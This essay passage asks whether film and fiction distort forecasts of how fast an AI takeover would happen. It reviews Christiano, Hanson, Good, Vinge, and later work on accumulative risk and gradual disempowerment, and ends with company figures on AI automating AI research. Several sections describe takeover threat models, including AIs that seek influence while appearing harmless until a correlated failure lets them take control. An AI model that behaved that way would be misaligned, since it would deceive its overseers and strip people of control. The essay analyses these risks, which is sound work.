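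The details about Llama are much better evidence than the resemblance to a film, though large collaborative projects can also produce sudden changes for everyone outside them. More than 100,000 people worked for years on the first atomic bombs, but the people of Hiroshima learned of the result in one morning. A critic with enough films to choose from can find one that resembles almost any forecast, and Lee uses films against slower scenarios as well. He thinks people fear losing control to billions of AIs partly because characters like C-3PO and HAL have taught them to expect machines with personalities and ambitions.

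The two accusations can both be right, because they concern different parts of a scenario. A fast takeover has an ending that few studios would want, but it can begin like a film, with one laboratory and one breakthrough. In 1990, the physicist and novelist John Cramer listed several ways good storytelling conflicts with accurate prediction, and Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, quoted the list on Overcoming Bias in 2006. Cramer's point that an overly powerful technology spoils the suspense supports Yudkowsky. Lee's view is supported by another item on the list, that a writer must focus on a small group even though real revolutions involve thousands of important people. Hanson added only that he would love to see a more detailed analysis.

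A forum post, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, proposes three questions for testing a prediction for this bias. Could the prediction be the plot of a successful book or film? Would people living through it say they lived in interesting times? Does it promise events within the next three or four decades? If the answer to all three is yes, that is a reason to be a little more sceptical of the prediction.

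The post's main example, the film *Contagion* (2011), does involve speed. In the film, people die within 48 hours of infection, and the virus reaches many people in every country within weeks. In the COVID-19 pandemic, people who died usually did so at least two weeks after exposure, and lockdowns spread around the world about four months after the pandemic began. A forecaster who used the test in 2019 would have been right to doubt the film's timetable, but might also have doubted that a pandemic was coming. The test is little help with AI, because a fast takeover and a slow displacement like the one in *Player Piano* could each earn three positive answers.

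### Christiano's misunderstood scenario

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, begins with what he calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano did not blame films for this image. He thought failure would probably look different, and he described two ways it might happen.

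In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might use it to reduce the number of complaints. This could improve policing at first, but eventually the easiest way to lower the number is to hide failures and stop people from complaining. Companies, investors and legislators face similar problems. People sense that something is wrong, but they may never all agree on it, and any country that slows down falls behind the others. Christiano expects human reasoning to lose its influence gradually as these systems improve by trial and error.

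The second failure ends suddenly. Developers train AIs by keeping whatever performs well, and an AI that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Such systems would be useful and appear harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set off a chain of failures, after which people could not get rid of the systems. The takeover is quick, but it depends on years of people putting AI into ordinary institutions. Christiano adds that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations move back towards the stereotype, because the same problems would then occur inside one laboratory.

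Some readers took the essay to be gentler than Christiano intended. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that its wording made people think the scenarios had no robot armies, and cited a *Vox* article that described humans becoming irrelevant rather than being conquered. Christiano agreed that the second failure was "more like Terminator". He thought that even in the first failure, robots would take over perhaps a year after people lost the ability to change course.

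He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it contained the last decisions that could have made a difference. He admitted that this made the first part misleading, since the whole period might look very short to an outsider. He wrote that if someone has surrounded the sun with solar collectors by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

This is direct evidence that telling time, the amount of text given to an event, can mislead people in the debate about AI. Christiano gave many paragraphs to the loss of influence and few words to the conquest, and readers concluded that there was no conquest. The pace of a serious forecast misled them, without any influence from films. Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that a vivid account of one risk could similarly stay in readers' minds until they thought of it as the main or only danger.

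Christiano's account still differs from the usual film, in which a hero discovers the plan in time. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described the most likely dangers as arising in a world where very few humans understand the most important areas of activity, so such a discovery would be unlikely.

### Hanson's blacksmith

Hanson has argued against a sudden takeover since 2008, basing his case on economics and the history of technology. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he doubts a scenario in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that a single person can usually beat, and within weeks the machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world.

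To do this, the project has to improve its software far faster than everyone else combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with one ten-thousandth of the world's capability. To catch up, it needs this many more doublings than the rest of the world:

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3

If it has four weeks, that is one extra doubling about every two days. Better software may help produce still better software, but if everyone benefits equally, the gap stays the same. Hanson asks what would give one small project such a large advantage. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of thousands of useful parts, so improving any one of them would not make the whole system vastly better.

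He compares the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everyone in town bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

One commenter objected that a new idea can reorganise things that already exist. Ships, trucks and ports existed before Malcolm McLean thought of moving goods in standard boxes, and doctors could wash their hands before Ignaz Semmelweis told them to. Both small ideas had large effects, but neither spread in weeks. Ports took years to adapt to containers, and many doctors resisted Semmelweis. An AI that could carry out its own ideas would avoid some of that delay, though it would still need factories or people for anything physical.

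In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said the sudden scenario was possible but thought that many people overestimated its probability. He asked how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps. Very highly cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the best locomotives of each period improved almost smoothly. Lumpiness also affects when people should prepare. If human-level AI could arrive in a single step at any time over two centuries, there is a half per cent chance of it next year, which may be enough to justify acting now. If it depends on thousands of small steps, people will see it coming.

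Hanson then thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate looks much less plausible after the progress of the following seven years, but the argument about lumpiness doesn't depend on it, because many small improvements can arrive very quickly. He made this distinction in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), writing that even in the industrial revolution, "fast" did not mean "lumpy".

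He also took seriously the possibility that AI could quickly come to dominate the economy. People who owned neither AIs nor the things AIs need, such as land and energy, could then lose their wages and most of their wealth. He suggested insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. This scenario doesn't need a villain who seizes power, but most of humanity could still starve without enough charity.

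### Which came first, the idea or the stories?

If stories gave researchers their sense of speed, the stories should have come before the researchers' arguments and moved at a similar pace. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He compared this to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a scholar warns that machines are evolving and will replace humanity. The novel came first, but its machines evolve over generations, so Turing probably didn't get the word "soon" from it.

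In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the classic argument for a takeoff. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

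Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Asimov had used the idea in "The Evitable Conflict" in 1950, before Good's essay. But Asimov's version seems to take years, and Good's argument does not specify a speed.

To see why, suppose that the first machine needs one year to design its successor, and that each later design takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total time for all the designs is

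1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 / (1 − r) years

When r is 0.5, the series takes two years, and when r is 0.9, it takes ten. If r is 1 or more, the designs never speed up and the total time has no limit. Real machines would reach physical limits before completing an infinite series, but the sum shows how strongly the timescale depends on r. Good's reasoning is compatible with all these values, and novels can't establish which one is right.

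Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented an essay on "the coming technological singularity" at a NASA symposium. He expected that people could create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he thought change would then become too fast and strange to predict.

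Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect. Those who tried to work out what technology might do increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible beings millions of years in the future, but careful extrapolation now put such beings close to the present.

Vinge had himself struggled to write about superhuman intelligence. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer has increased. In a later note on the story, he recalled trying to write a similar one about the first human to receive this treatment. John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought stories from Williamson and Asimov, began his rejection letter by saying that Vinge couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters pass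 the crucial years in a kind of suspended time and come out to find that the rest of humanity has gone. Vinge skipped over the singularity because he thought no human could describe it.

In these examples, an expectation about AI limited what writers could do with time in their stories. But Vinge's essay also contains the clearest case of a story's pace being used in the argument. When discussing how quickly things might change, he mentions Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which intelligent cells transform the world within hours. He seems to use it as an illustration, and his own estimate doesn't rest on it.

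Yudkowsky found a smaller case in his own behaviour. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to make people much smarter, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. If people this familiar with the subject can argue from fiction without noticing, it probably happens fairly often.

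Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, gives a reason for this mixture of argument and fiction. Academics avoid the more distant future because it is hard to say anything rigorous about it, so most discussion of it takes place in science fiction. For decades, researchers who wanted to think about superintelligence had few other places to start.

None of this shows that researchers took their views on how fast AI will advance from films. The best-known films show wars and chases, and a forecaster who copied *The Terminator* would predict three decades of fighting, not a takeover within days. Researchers may more easily have picked up from films the idea of a single machine with its own plan, which is common in both fast and slow films and which Lee and Hanson both think unlikely.

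### What the screen can't show

A calculation with invented numbers makes it easier to see what a preference for good stories would do. Suppose that an AI takeover would be sudden with a chance of 0.3, contested with a chance of 0.2, and slow with a chance of 0.5. Suppose also that writers imagine each kind exactly as often as it would really happen. Studios then film 5 per cent of the sudden scenarios, 90 per cent of the contested ones and 10 per cent of the slow ones. The share of each kind on the screen is

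chance × filming rate / sum of (chance × filming rate) for all three kinds

The three products are 0.015, 0.18 and 0.05, which add up to 0.245. About 6 per cent of the takeovers on screen are therefore sudden, 73 per cent contested and 20 per cent slow. Viewers who treated films as a fair sample would think a contested takeover is more than three times as likely as it really is.

A viewer who learns about the studios' preferences should stop counting those films as support for a long contest. It is harder to say what the viewer should believe instead, because quite different chances can produce the same films:

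| | Sudden | Contested | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A: real chance | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Example A: filming rate | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Example B: real chance | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Example B: filming rate | 1.25% | 90% | 8.3% |
| Example C: real chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Example C: filming rate | 7.5% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Share on screen in all three | 6% | 73% | 20% |

Most takeovers are sudden in Example B and slow in Example C. The real chances could be worked out from the exact filming rates, but nobody knows those rates. Even that calculation would overstate fiction's value as evidence, because it assumes that writers imagine futures in proportion to their true chances, which they have no way of doing. Correcting for which stories get filmed removes false support for the contested takeover, but any conclusion about pace then has to rely on whatever other evidence there is. Studios'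 avoidance of sudden or slow endings doesn't show that a real takeover would be of the kind they avoid.

An argument can also come from a story and be correct. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs, the year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Anyone who had dismissed his idea as science fiction would have been wrong about the physics, even though the novel was one of its sources. Similarly, Lee's observation that fast takeoff resembles a film is a reason to check the premises of fast takeoff, but it doesn't test them, as his figures about Llama and Hanson's question about small projects do.

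### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the 2020s, researchers began to treat slow catastrophe as a separate kind of existential risk. In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive risks, in which AI causes an abrupt disaster, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms add up. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights could weaken society until a further shock caused an irreversible collapse. Bostrom's scale and the film plots that Lee describes largely leave out this kind of collapse, because it doesn't require any single AI to become superintelligent or seek control.

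In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues coined the term "gradual disempowerment". They argued that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to run them. As AIs replace workers, produce more of the culture and take over administration, these institutions could stop serving human interests, and the changes would reinforce one another. A government that no longer depends on its citizens for taxes or soldiers has less reason to listen to them.

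In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. In practice, he argues, people notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means and organise, so a gradual trend may branch, reverse or suddenly jump. Kasirzadeh uses the image of a frog that stays in slowly heating water, but according to *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, real frogs jump out however slowly the water heats.

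Jedlička thinks that leaving conflict out of a forecast makes it less realistic, because history is full of conflict. This complicates correcting for good-story bias, since a forecaster might leave conflict out because it makes a better film. His examples of resistance don't show that resistance would succeed. Christiano also expects reform movements but thinks they would be aimed at the wrong targets, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why protest might become less effective. The disagreement is about whether people would have a real chance of winning, which they may not have even in a scenario that includes a fight.

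Jedlička also describes how beliefs about speed could affect events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI, which could come before any AI was capable of a takeover. A government that expected a takeoff within months might seize laboratories or threaten a rival, whereas one that expected it to take decades might do nothing. If stories influence those expectations, they could change the pace of real events even where they don't affect researchers' arguments.

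### How much of AI research AI now does

Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research are more direct evidence about the speed of takeoff than any argument about stories, although AI companies produce most of these measurements themselves. Lee predicted in 2024 that coding agents might write 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the code for the next generation of models within a few years. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind these last two figures.

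Lee expected that even a full handover from human programmers wouldn't necessarily cause a sudden increase in productivity, because AIs would already be doing most of the work. A simple model suggests otherwise. If AI does its share of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / share of the work left to people

With 80 per cent of the work automated, the project goes five times faster, with 95 per cent twenty times faster, and with 99 per cent a hundred times faster. The automated share can therefore rise smoothly while most of the acceleration comes at the end. A commenter on Lee's essay similarly argued that self-improvement becomes the main force only after the last few human bottlenecks are gone. Lee's best reply is that some bottlenecks aren't programming. Someone has to build the data centres and persuade experts to supply specialised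 data, and automated coding doesn't speed up construction.

Judgement may be another bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle how well AI can do research, but they suggest that the share of a company's code that AI writes overstates how much of its research AI can do alone.

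A self-reinforcing takeoff should eventually make AIs improve faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In its data up to September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than in earlier years but roughly steady, so the index shows no clear sign of a runaway process. Any sign would also come late, because AIs that Claude helped to develop in August would mostly appear in later scores.
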